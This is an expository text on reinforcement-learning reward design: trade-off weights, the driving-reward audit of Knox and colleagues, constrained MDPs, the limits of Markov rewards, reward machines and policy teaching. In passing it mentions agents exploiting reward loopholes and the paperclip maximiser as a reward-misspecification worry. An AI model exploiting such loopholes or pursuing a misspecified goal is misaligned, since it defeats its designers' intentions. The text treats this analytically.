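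Some designers deliberately set the rate at which one goal trades off against another. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), researchers train search agents with a reward for the final answer, scored from 0 to 1, plus 0.25 times a score for progress in retrieving information, also from 0 to 1. They chose 0.25 so that a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. Before training with this reward, they used 3,840 saved runs to check how often various weights would reverse the ranking of two answers. Retrieval credit can still decide the ranking when answers are partly correct. An answer that scores 0.8 with no retrieval credit earns a total of 0.8, while one that scores 0.6 with full credit earns 0.85.

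### What a crash costs in published driving research

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, calculated how much of one outcome other researchers' reward functions trade for another. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find from a top robotics or machine-learning venue and some from respected venues that specialise in driving. They arbitrarily picked 10 of the 19 for close study and wrote to the authors for missing details.

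They applied eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a problem, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping: rewards for how to drive, mixed in with rewards for outcomes | Clearly present in 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference order: does the return rank two trips as people would? | 7 of 9 reward functions rank a crash above staying parked |
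| Risk tolerance: what crash rate is acceptable? | 0 of 9 are as strict as a drunk teenage driver |
| Loopholes the agent can learn | No blatant cases; one racing car hugged the centre of the track |
| Missing outcomes, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Outcomes counted twice, such as crash damage and repair costs | No count |
| Tuning the reward by trial and error | 8 of the 8 groups who described their process |
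| Incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 papers |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. They assumed that anyone would prefer the parked car. One of the ten tasks did not seem to allow collisions. Under seven of the other nine reward functions, the crash has the higher return. In the reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, each metre of progress adds 1 point and total collision damage subtracts 0.00002 points. On a one-kilometre route, the crash has a return of 501, compared with 0 for staying parked.

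The third check asks how often a car may crash before staying parked becomes the better choice. Let q be the probability that a trip succeeds. Driving and parking are equally good when

G(parked) = q · G(success) + (1 − q) · G(crash)

One of the two reward functions that passed the second check is for crossing an intersection. It gives −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues estimate returns of −1 for staying parked until time runs out, −10.1 for a crash halfway and 0.8 for a successful crossing. The equation gives q = 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.835, so driving has the higher expected return as long as the car crashes on fewer than 16.5% of trips. A full trip is about 20 metres and a crashed one is half that, so a 16.5% crash rate means about one crash every 110 metres.

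The strictest of the nine reward functions allows about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States crash about 2,000 times less often. (The one-per-kilometre figure follows from a crash return of about −2,342, calculated from the reward function as the appendix defines it, not from the −515.71 that the appendix prints.)

These are estimates, because Knox and colleagues had to assume route lengths and speeds for several papers. One of the nine tasks was also a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. But the gap is so large that reasonable changes to the assumptions would hardly close it.

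The low crash penalties in these reward functions may have been deliberate. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may learn not to drive, which is the right choice at its skill level but stops it from improving. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, since a penalty that suits a beginner is too small for a competent driver.

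Trial and error helps to explain the numbers. All eight groups who described their process had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or terms until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. Because they were adjusting the reward to make training succeed, how heavily it weighed a crash against other outcomes was a by-product.

### Settings outside the reward function

Only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward function, discount factor, step length and rule for ending a run. Without all four, a reader can't work out the exchange rates. The table below shows how much these details matter in the intersection task. The first row uses Knox and colleagues' returns, which ignore discounting. Each of the other rows changes one setting and keeps the same three reward numbers.

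| Setting | Parked | Crash | Success | Crash rate at which parking becomes better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, 0.2-second steps, 20-second limit | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 | 16.5% |
| Discount factor of 0.99 | −0.63 | −9.23 | 0.64 | 13% |
| 0.1-second steps | −2 | −10.2 | 0.6 | 24% |
| 60-second limit | −3 | −10.1 | 0.8 | 35% |

The car loses 0.01 reward per step and 10 for a collision, so halving the step length doubles the penalty for each second but leaves the collision penalty unchanged. A longer time limit increases the total penalty for parking, which makes a risky crossing more attractive by comparison. The task had a time limit of 20 seconds where the view was clear and 60 where something blocked it.

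Discounting makes the car slightly more cautious here, because the crash comes early and much of the reward lost by parking comes late. It makes the drone less cautious. With γ = 0.9 and the wind striking on the third step of the detour, the switching point rises from 2.22 to about 3.57, mainly because the detour delays the delivery and so reduces its discounted value. At p = 3, the drone would therefore fly over the playground again.

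The rule for ending a run can matter more than the penalty written into the reward. Another of the ten reward functions gives up to 1 point per tenth of a second for driving well and subtracts 1 point for a crash. On its own, that penalty cancels out only a tenth of a second of good driving. But a crash also ends the run, so a car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route loses the 600 points it would have earned on the other half. If the car could carry on after a crash, nearly all of the deterrent would disappear.

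A designer can choose exchange rates openly by expressing every outcome in money, as Knox and colleagues propose for driving. Some conversions already exist. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure that agencies use to price small reductions in the risk of death. Other outcomes, such as a traffic offence, are harder to convert because the figure has to cover any fine, hours in court or time in prison, as well as the cost to everyone else.

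### Policies that no weights select

Even a designer who can pick any weights can't reach every policy. Suppose a drone supplies two clinics and has three possible policies. The first makes 10 deliveries a week to clinic A and none to clinic B, or (10, 0). The second does the reverse, (0, 10). The third serves both but loses time flying between them, so it makes 4 to each, or (4, 4).

If clinic A's deliveries have a weight of w and clinic B's have a weight of 1 − w, the three policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two scores is always at least 5, so the third policy, the shared route, never scores highest. As the designer raises w from 0 to 1, the drone serves only clinic B until w = 0.5 and only clinic A after that. If the shared route made 6 deliveries to each clinic instead of 4, it would score highest for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

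The (4, 4) policy is still a sensible candidate, because neither of the others is better for both clinics. Policies with this property form the Pareto front. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that the front can have concave regions, where it curves inwards as it does at (4, 4), and that no linear weighting gives the policies there the highest score.

If only the averages matter, though, weighted sums miss nothing worth having. A drone that tosses a coin each week to decide which clinic to serve averages (5, 5), which is better for both clinics than (4, 4). Likewise, for any policy that lies inside the line between two others, some random mix of those two is better for both clinics. But weighted sums don't single out the coin toss, because at w = 0.5 it scores 5, the same as serving clinic A every week.

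The coin toss is acceptable if a good week makes up for a bad one, as it does when the clinics can store what they receive. If their patients need fresh blood every week, a clinic that gets 10 deliveries one week and none the next is worse off than one that gets 4 every week. Mixing is also a poor choice when the harm is irreversible, when there will be only a few runs, or when some people gain and others lose.

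People sometimes prefer a gamble to a certain outcome with the same average result. Knox and colleagues compare a ride service that always drops its passengers halfway with one that cancels half of its trips and completes the rest. The researchers would rather use the second, but both make the same average progress, so a reward for average progress cannot distinguish between them.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an example where averaging over people hides harm. Four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient does worse than with medication. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and halves the rate of harm. The paper subtracts a penalty, β times the estimated rate of harm. Giving up one unit of outcome avoids two of the four harmful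 decisions, so the safer policy scores higher if β is above 0.5. β is another exchange rate that someone has to choose, and the penalty depends on an estimate that no data can fully check, because nobody observes the same patient's outcome under both treatments.

### Limits instead of prices

People often know how much of a bad outcome they will accept, but not how to weigh it against their other goals. The hospital in the drone example wants at most one crossing in ten runs, but has no view on how many steps a crossing is worth. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, argues that most problems are easiest to specify with several objectives. A constrained MDP counts costs separately from the reward. The designer sets a limit d and asks for the policy with the highest return J(π) among those whose expected cost J_C(π) is at most d.

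Prices and limits are closely connected. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard way to turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of [ J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) ]

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy and can be dropped, which leaves the ordinary return minus λ for each unit of cost. This is the drone's reward with p = λ. When the limit restricts the agent, the right λ is the penalty weight at which the best policy just meets that limit.

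The table shows the right λ for three versions of the drone's task. In the third version, stronger wind blows the drone over the playground on half of its detours.

| Limit on crossings per run | Wind | λ | Best policy within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Original | 2.22 to 50 | Always the detour |
| 0.5 | Original | 2.22 | Short route on 44% of runs, detour on 56% |
| 0.1 | Stronger | 10 | Detour on 20% of runs, otherwise stay at base |

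At a limit of 0.5, λ also gives the rate at which average return rises as the limit is relaxed. Raising the limit to 0.6 lets the drone take the short route more often and increases its average return by 0.1 × 2.22 ≈ 0.22. The best policy in the last two rows is a mixture of the two routes, and Roy and colleagues note that constrained MDPs can require randomised policies. Setting the weight to λ = 2.22 does not by itself produce the right mixture, because the two routes are then tied under the penalised reward. Flying the short route every time is just as good by that measure, although it breaks the limit on average.

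The limit is the same in the first and last rows, and only the wind has changed. A penalty of 3 no longer keeps the drone off the short route, and a penalty of 40 now grounds it. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out more generally that the right coefficients depend on the transition probabilities, which the designer usually doesn't know. According to the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), good coefficients for fixed penalties can be hard to find, and fixed penalties don't guarantee that the agent will stay strictly within the limits.

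Many algorithms therefore let the designer set a limit on cost, then adjust the weight λ while the agent learns. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), the policy adapts quickly to the current λ, and λ rises slowly until the agent meets the limit. Even if λ starts at the right value, it can go wrong because the policy is only partly trained at each stage. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) uses feedback control, as a thermostat does, to keep correcting λ as the agent finds new ways to earn reward that also raise costs.

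### Is one number enough?

These technical points became part of a larger dispute in 2021, when Silver, Singh and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind proposed in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Their main evidence was AlphaZero, a program that learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go from a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. They argued that a rich environment would demand many abilities even if the reward were as simple as one point for each round pebble collected. On conflicting aims, they wrote that a scalar reward (a single number) "can represent weighted combinations of objectives".

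Vamplew and colleagues answered that weighted combinations cannot reach the concave parts of the Pareto front, and that a single number cannot represent some preferences at all. An example is a strict priority, in which no amount of speed makes up for any loss of safety. They also wrote that the brain may have something like a common currency for food, water and other goods, but that the relative values of these goods change with context. Food, for example, is more valuable to a hungry animal.

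Parts of this criticism are mistaken. A reward function can give a larger reward for food when the animal is hungry, as long as hunger is part of the state. When an agent has finitely many policies to choose from, a large enough weight has the same effect as a strict priority, as any penalty above 50 does for the drone. The concave dip prevents a weighted sum from selecting the (4, 4) policy, but a single reward need not be a weighted sum. Suppose the state includes a count of deliveries, and at the end of each week the drone receives a reward equal to the smaller of the two clinics' totals. The three policies then receive 0, 0 and 4, and the coin toss also gets 0.

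Silver and colleagues also made a different claim from the one that the Pareto argument is meant to refute. In a footnote, they distinguish the reward hypothesis, which holds that rewards can represent all goals, from their own hypothesis, which is about the abilities that arise from pursuing any one such goal. An agent could become highly capable by maximising a reward that misrepresents what its designers want.

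Silver and colleagues suggest that intelligence may emerge under many different rewards. If so, an agent's competence is no evidence that its reward contains the right trade-offs. This is a reason for anyone who wants to control an agent to worry, and Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case on this point. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They add that *Reward is enough* gives no guidance on which reward would suit an AI that has to act in line with human interests.

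One practical argument against a single reward number is that adding the reward components together discards information. An agent that receives only the total has no way to detect which component changed, and has to relearn when priorities shift. An agent that receives each component separately can learn a set of policies in advance, one for each balance of priorities, and switch between them when someone changes the balance. It can also report which trade-off caused a bad outcome and what a different trade-off would have led to.

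Other work supports the critics on what rewards can represent. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a reward that depends only on the state and action, and stays fixed over time, cannot capture some goals, including those of constrained MDPs. Satinder Singh co-wrote both this paper and *Reward is enough*. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* claims to prove similar limits for several classes of task. Neither result counts against the claim that maximising reward can produce intelligence.

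Knox and colleagues observe that even when the objectives are kept separate and an agent learns policies for many different weightings, someone often still has to choose one weighting before the agent can act. They add that their sanity checks apply to that choice too. The advantage of keeping the objectives separate is that the person choosing can first see what each option would deliver, in crashes and minutes.

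## Is there a reward function for every behaviour one might want?

No weighting of deliveries could select the drone policy that served both clinics. But a designer can instead assign any number she likes to each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, and she can make any single policy of this kind optimal by giving a reward of 0 to the action she wants in each state and −1 to every other action. The wanted policy then earns a return of 0, the highest possible, and any policy that ever takes a different action earns less. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that expressing a task is "rather trivial" if the task is just one such policy.

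This reward has an advantage over the playground penalty, because it makes the same policy optimal whatever the wind does. But to write it, the designer must know the right action in every state, including every place the wind might carry the drone. The agent was supposed to find those actions for her, and if she already knows them, she can program the drone to follow them. The reward is also a poor guide for an agent whose training stops short of the optimum, since a harmless wobble and a turn towards the playground get the same penalty of 1.

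### What counts as a task

People rarely have one exact policy in mind. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who only maximises reward. They ask whether Alice can always find a Markov reward that conveys her task to Bob. A Markov reward depends only on the current step, as every reward in the definition of an MDP does, and not on what happened earlier. They consider three forms that Alice's task might take:

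- A set of acceptable policies. Alice sorts the deterministic policies into good and bad. A reward function expresses her task if all the good policies are optimal from the start state and all the bad ones are worse. Under a looser criterion, the good policies may have different returns as long as each beats every bad one.
- An ordering of policies. Naming only the best policy for reaching a goal does not distinguish an agent that walks into a fire from one that never leaves the start. An ordering can rank the second above the first.
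- An ordering of trajectories, which are runs of a fixed length. Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point in under twenty.

For each form, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no Markov reward. One small example is enough for all three.

### Two flights on different sides of town

The example has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. Suppose a drone flies once every morning and once every evening, each time over either the north or the south side of town. Residents don't mind which flight passes over them, but nobody wants to hear the drone twice in one day. The acceptable policies are north then south (NS) and south then north (SN), while NN and SS are unacceptable.

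Let m(N) and m(S) be the rewards for the two morning choices, and e(N) and e(S) the rewards for the evening ones. Evening follows morning whatever the drone does, so every policy has the same discounted number of morning flights, D, and of evening flights, E. The expected returns are:

- J(NS) = D·m(N) + E·e(S)
- J(SN) = D·m(S) + E·e(N)
- J(NN) = D·m(N) + E·e(N)
- J(SS) = D·m(S) + E·e(S)

The first two returns contain the same four terms as the last two, so

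J(NS) + J(SN) = J(NN) + J(SS)

If NS and SN are both optimal, each returns the maximum, M, so the left side equals 2M. The right side must then also equal 2M, and since neither NN nor SS can return more than M, both must return exactly M. All four policies are therefore optimal, whatever rewards the designer chose. The looser criterion, that both good policies return more than both bad ones, can't be met either, because the left side would then be larger than the right.

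Abel and colleagues also show that changing the transitions or the discount factor does not help. Any policy that is not optimal can be improved by changing its action in a single state. If NS were optimal and SN were not, one such change would improve SN. But changing SN in one state gives either NN or SS, so one of those would be better than SN.

Abel and colleagues' other example is less troubling. In it, Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. No reward can distinguish two policies that behave identically in every state they visit, but Alice could not observe the difference between them either.

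### Which sets of policies can be optimal

When a task is defined as a set of optimal policies, Skalse and Abate show that a reward exists for it exactly when the set consists of all policies that choose only from a fixed list of one or more allowed actions in each state. For any such set, the reward from the start of this section, with 0 for every allowed action and −1 for the rest, makes exactly those policies optimal. No other kind of set works, because all optimal policies share the same optimal action values, so an action that is best in one of them is best in all of them.

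The drone's residents want the choice in one state to depend on the choice in another, which separate lists cannot express. The four flight policies form 15 non-empty sets, and 9 of them fit the rule. Under the looser criterion, 13 fit, and the only two that fail are "different sides" and its opposite, "the same side both times".

Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by generating small environments, usually with four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95. For each data point they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share that had one was clearly higher under the looser criterion, and it fell as the acceptable policies became more numerous or more different from one another.

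Skalse and Abate's rule lets us calculate how severe the strict criterion is. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies and 3,240 pairs of them. If the agent visits every state whatever it does, the two policies in a pair can be the only optimal deterministic ones if they differ in exactly one state, as 324 pairs (10%) do. Designers don't choose policies at random, though, so these figures don't measure how often a real task lacks a reward.

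Abel and colleagues also tested a designed reward on a 4 × 3 grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Under both, an agent next to the fire chose moves that could not lead into it and relied on slips to make progress. Over 50 training runs of 250 episodes each, an agent with the designed reward quickly learned one of the two policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the agent on average fell slightly short of matching either one. Since the algorithm had computed the designed reward from the two policies, the experiment mainly confirms that the construction works.

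The rule also excludes any task that requires randomness. Skalse and Abate's example is playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. If that policy is optimal, all three actions are on the list of allowed actions, so always playing rock is optimal too. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes the drone's mixture of 44% short routes and 56% detours the only optimal policy. Entropy regularisation can make a random policy uniquely optimal, but the entropy bonus depends on all the agent's action probabilities, so it isn't a reward for a state and action.

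### Ranking every policy, not only the best

For most of their results, Skalse and Abate use a stricter definition, in which a reward function expresses a task only if it ranks all policies correctly, including random ones. They point out that an agent in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. They study three classes of task and conclude that Markov rewards cannot express most tasks in each class.

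One class has several objectives. Suppose the designer with two clinics ranks policies by the average number of deliveries to whichever clinic gets fewer. Skalse and Abate prove that if a ranking depends only on the expected returns of several separate rewards, a single reward can reproduce it only if a weighted sum of those rewards does. No weighted sum reproduces the designer's ranking unless the same clinic gets fewer deliveries under every policy, so otherwise no single reward on the same states and actions can reproduce it.

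The theorem also covers strict priorities. A penalty above 50 was as good as a strict priority for the drone, but it only had to pick the best of three policies. Suppose the drone flies the short route on 9.9% of runs and otherwise stays at base. It makes 0.099 crossings per run, slightly fewer than the detour's 0.1, but its return before the penalty is about 0.7, compared with the detour's 5. Strict priority for safety ranks this policy above the detour, while a penalty of 60 ranks it below. A much larger penalty would rank this pair correctly, but any finite penalty misranks some pairs with closer crossing rates.

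Risk aversion causes a different difficulty. A cautious operator might prefer a policy that always returns 5 to one that returns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this caution by applying to the payoff a function that flattens out as the payoff grows. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can transform the returns of all conceivable runs in this way. A new Markov reward that keeps the runs in the same order can only multiply their returns by a positive constant and add a constant. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, but a Markov reward does not depend on past earnings.

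There are exceptions if we consider only the runs possible in one particular environment. If the environment is a tree, where only one path leads to each final state, the designer can transform the returns however she likes. But she would need to know the environment in detail, and the reward would no longer produce the same behaviour in a different environment.

Skalse and Abate's third class, modal tasks, concerns what the agent could do. Their example is an instruction that the agent always be able to return to its starting state, whether or not it ever does. In a single environment, an ordinary reward can express such a task. For the drone, the designer would list every situation in which it could no longer get home and penalise each one. If the wind changed, the list would be wrong. No single reward expresses the task in all environments, unless the task never depended on what was possible.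 Such instructions are useful because a simulator may understate the danger of a state close to disaster, and an agent that keeps its options open is less exposed to that error.

### When does the reward hypothesis hold?

These results appear to refute the reward hypothesis, the claim that rewards can represent every goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the conditions a goal must meet for a reward to represent it. The paper defines a goal as a preference between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles that lead to different histories. It proves that a Markov reward can represent the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

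| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two gambles can be compared, even if the verdict is a tie | Justice and mercy, if neither can be weighed against the other |
| Transitivity | No cycles of preference | A over B, B over C and C over A |
| Independence | Mixing both gambles with the same third one, at the same odds, leaves the preference unchanged | A limit on average crossings |
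| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some odds of A and C are exactly as good as B | Strict priority of safety over speed |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories only scales the strength of the preference between them | Different sides of town each day |

The first four axioms guarantee a utility u for every history, and the preferred gamble is the one with the higher expected utility. They also guarantee a reward, because if the reward for each step is the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole run. But this reward can depend on everything that has happened since the start, so computing it may require a complete memory.

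The fifth axiom removes that dependence. If t is a first step and A and B are two ways of continuing, it requires that

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. The drone's residents violate this axiom. After a northern flight in the morning they prefer a southern one in the evening, so u(south) must exceed u(north). After a southern flight they prefer a northern one, so the reverse must hold as well.

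Bowling and colleagues use a small example to show that constrained MDPs can violate independence, and the drone's task gives another. Suppose the hospital allows at most 0.5 crossings per run on average and otherwise wants the highest return. Staying at base returns 0 with no crossings, and the short route returns 7 with one. The hospital prefers staying at base because the short route breaks the limit. This preference reverses when each option is mixed half and half with staying at base. The first mixture still returns 0, while the second returns 3.5 with 0.5 crossings on average, which is within the limit.

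Bowling and colleagues accept that people often violate these axioms, but answer that how someone pursues a goal is distinct from the goal itself. This reply does not cover the hospital, whose limit is part of its goal. Defenders of the hypothesis can call such a limit irrational, but the designer still has to find a reward for it, and no single reward ranks all policies as the limit does. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar point about completeness, arguing that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must give up goals that cannot be compared or measured on a common scale.

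### Giving the agent a memory

The most common reply to the negative results is to add the missing history to the state. If the evening state includes where the drone flew that morning, the designer can give a reward of 1 for an evening flight on the other side and 0 for everything else. Every optimal policy then satisfies the residents. The same method works for some forms of risk aversion. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the objective penalises variance heavily enough, the agent should choose the reward it did not receive, so that the total is always 1. It can do this if the state includes the first reward.

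Recording past events in the state gives the agent more to learn. If the state records which of two sides of town each of the last ten flights passed over, every situation has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, and the number doubles with each further flight recorded. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning.

A reward machine records only the part of the history that affects the reward. It has a small set of internal states and moves between them when certain events occur, and its current state helps determine the reward. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), an agent in a simulated office receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing three sub-tasks, but only if it completes them in the right order. Because the order is fixed, the machine only has to record how many sub-tasks the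 agent has completed.

The agent then learns in a combined task, where each state pairs a state of the environment with a state of the machine. The reward is Markov again, so ordinary algorithms work. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves for a related device, the reward monitor, that an optimal policy for the combined task needs no further memory. If the drone's map has 100 cells and the machine has four states, the agent has up to 400 situations to learn about, far fewer than if it had to track its full history. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists this approach as more expressive than Markov rewards while still allowing the agent to compute values step by step.

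Someone still has to write the machine and specify which events it responds to. A standard reward machine also outputs fixed numbers, so it cannot represent rewards with random noise, a limitation that *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) tries to address. And no reward can express some goals, however much the agent remembers. The hospital's limit applies to the average over all possible runs, which the record of a single run does not contain. A record of past flights could be used to enforce a different rule, a cap on the actual number of crossings.

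### Using several rewards with thresholds

Another reply is to use several rewards instead of one. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) sets a minimum expected return for each reward and counts a policy as acceptable if it meets every minimum. With enough rewards, this method can separate any set of good deterministic policies from the bad ones, as long as no good policy behaves identically to a bad one.

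Miura's solution to the two-state problem needs two rewards. In the drone's version, a southern flight earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and a northern flight earns 0 on both. The minimums are 2 and −8, so the discounted number of southern flights must lie between 2 and 8. With γ = 0.9, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | First return (minimum 2) | Second return (minimum −8) | Acceptable? |
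|---|---|---|---|
| North, north | 0 | 0 | No |
| North, south | 4.74 | −4.74 | Yes |
| South, north | 5.26 | −5.26 | Yes |
| South, south | 10 | −10 | No |

The state needs no extra memory, but the number of rewards can grow quickly. Miura's proof allows up to one reward for each bad policy. In an environment with four states and three actions, that would be up to 79 rewards if two policies are good. A smaller set is often enough, but the paper gives no algorithm for finding one. The thresholds only divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable, so a designer who wants the best acceptable policy needs another objective.

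Miura's guarantee for every such set covers only deterministic policies, not a drone that chooses a side by tossing a coin before every flight. That drone's discounted number of southern flights averages 5, so it meets both minimums, but on half of all days it flies over the same side twice. No other thresholds can exclude it without also excluding at least one of the two good policies, because its average returns are exactly halfway between theirs.

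## Can the reward that yields a target policy be computed?

For a small task with known transition probabilities, a designer can compute a reward that yields her target policy, meaning the policy she wants the agent to end up with. She can describe every reward function that makes this policy optimal and find the one that differs least from the original. This gets harder the less she knows about the task, the agent or exactly what she wants.

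### The inequalities behind a suitable reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how to recover an agent's reward function from its optimal behaviour. They first characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy π is optimal. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this characterisation from the rule that an optimal policy takes the action with the highest value. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let R be the column vector of rewards, one for each state.

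1. Let P_π be the table of transition probabilities under π. Row s gives the chance of moving from s to each state when the agent takes the action that π prescribes in s. The column V of state values satisfies V = R + γP_πV, because each state is worth its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next.
2. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each entry of the inverse matrix is the discounted number of visits that the agent can expect to make to one state when it starts from another.
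3. Let P_a be the transition table for an agent that takes action a in every state. The policy is optimal if the agent can't gain by switching to another action in any state. The reward for being in s is the same whatever the agent does there, so only the next states matter, and the condition is P_πV ≥ P_aV for every action a.

Putting the second step into the third gives the inequalities:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

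There is one inequality for each state and each alternative action, so a grid with 100 states and four moves has 300 inequalities. Each is linear in the rewards because everything except R is a known number. Tan and Hartman's sensitivity ranges come from the same kind of comparison, but they show how far a given reward can change before the optimal policy changes. Ng and Russell start from a policy and find all the rewards that make it optimal.

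A reward of 0 everywhere satisfies every inequality, because it makes all policies equally good. To exclude useless answers like this, the designer can replace the 0 on the right-hand side with a small positive margin ε, which makes the target policy strictly better than any other.

Some policies can't meet the stricter condition if the reward depends only on the state. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, give an example with two states and two actions, stay and move. Suppose the designer wants the agent to stay in whichever state it is in. Staying in a state is strictly best only if that state has a higher reward than the other, so staying can't be strictly best in both. If the reward can also depend on the action, the designer can reward the agent for staying.

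### The cheapest change that works

Zhang and Parkes wanted to influence agents that nobody can reprogram, such as students, shoppers and website users. In their version of the problem, policy teaching, an interested party adds an incentive Δ(s) to the agent's own reward in each state, and the agent plans for the sum, R + Δ. The party can't punish the agent and has a budget D. The cheapest incentive is the solution to a linear program, a standard type of problem in which the quantity to minimise and all the constraints are linear:

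minimise V_Δ(start), subject to

- (P_T − P_a)(I − γP_T)⁻¹(R + Δ) ≥ ε for every action a other than the target action
- V_Δ(start) ≤ D
- Δ(s) ≥ 0 for every state s

P_T is the transition table under the target policy. V_Δ(start) is the expected discounted total of incentives the agent collects by following the target policy from the start. If no incentive within the budget gives the required margin, the program has no solution, so the party learns that the task is impossible. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) presents a linear program for the same problem and extends its methods to targets that specify only part of a policy.

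The drone has a choice only at base, where the detour has to beat both the short route and staying put. Without discounting, ε is the margin by which the detour's return must exceed the other two, and we can set it to 0.1. Under the original reward, the short route returns 7, the detour 5 and staying at base 0. If the designer adds a bonus x for reaching the first cell of the detour, she needs 5 + x ≥ 7 + 0.1, so the smallest bonus is 2.1. No other scheme of bonuses has a smaller total, because the drone has to collect at least 2.1 more in bonuses on the detour than on the short route, and every bonus it collects on the detour counts towards the total.

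The playground penalty breaks the rule against punishment, but the same method works for it. With a penalty of p for each crossing, the two inequalities are:

- 5 − 0.1p ≥ 7 − p + ε
- 5 − 0.1p ≥ ε

At ε = 0.1, any penalty from about 2.33 to 49 satisfies both conditions. A designer who owns the drone has no reason to choose the smallest, since the penalty is not a real expense. She can instead solve another linear program for the penalty with the largest margin, which is p = 7. At that penalty, the detour returns 4.3 and both alternatives return 0.

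The larger margin protects her against errors in her model. Suppose stronger wind blows the drone over the playground on half of its detours. At p = 7, the detour still has the higher return, 1.5 against 0 for the short route. At p = 2.33, the drone goes back to the short route. The larger margin also limits the harm from imperfect training. If training leaves the drone 0.43 short of the best possible return, it still flies the detour on at least 90% of its runs at p = 7, but might never fly it at p = 2.33.

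### When more than one policy would do

A designer often has preferences over many policies rather than a single target. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, represent these preferences as the designer's own reward function. Of the policies that limited incentives can induce, the designer wants the agent to follow the one that scores highest under that function. Zhang and Parkes prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

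Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. An agent considers n items in turn and decides whether to take each one. Taking an item lowers the agent's reward by the item's weight, while the interested party gains the item's value. Without incentives the agent takes nothing, but an incentive equal to an item's weight is enough to make it take that item. Choosing which items to incentivise within the budget is therefore a knapsack problem, with the budget as the bag's capacity.

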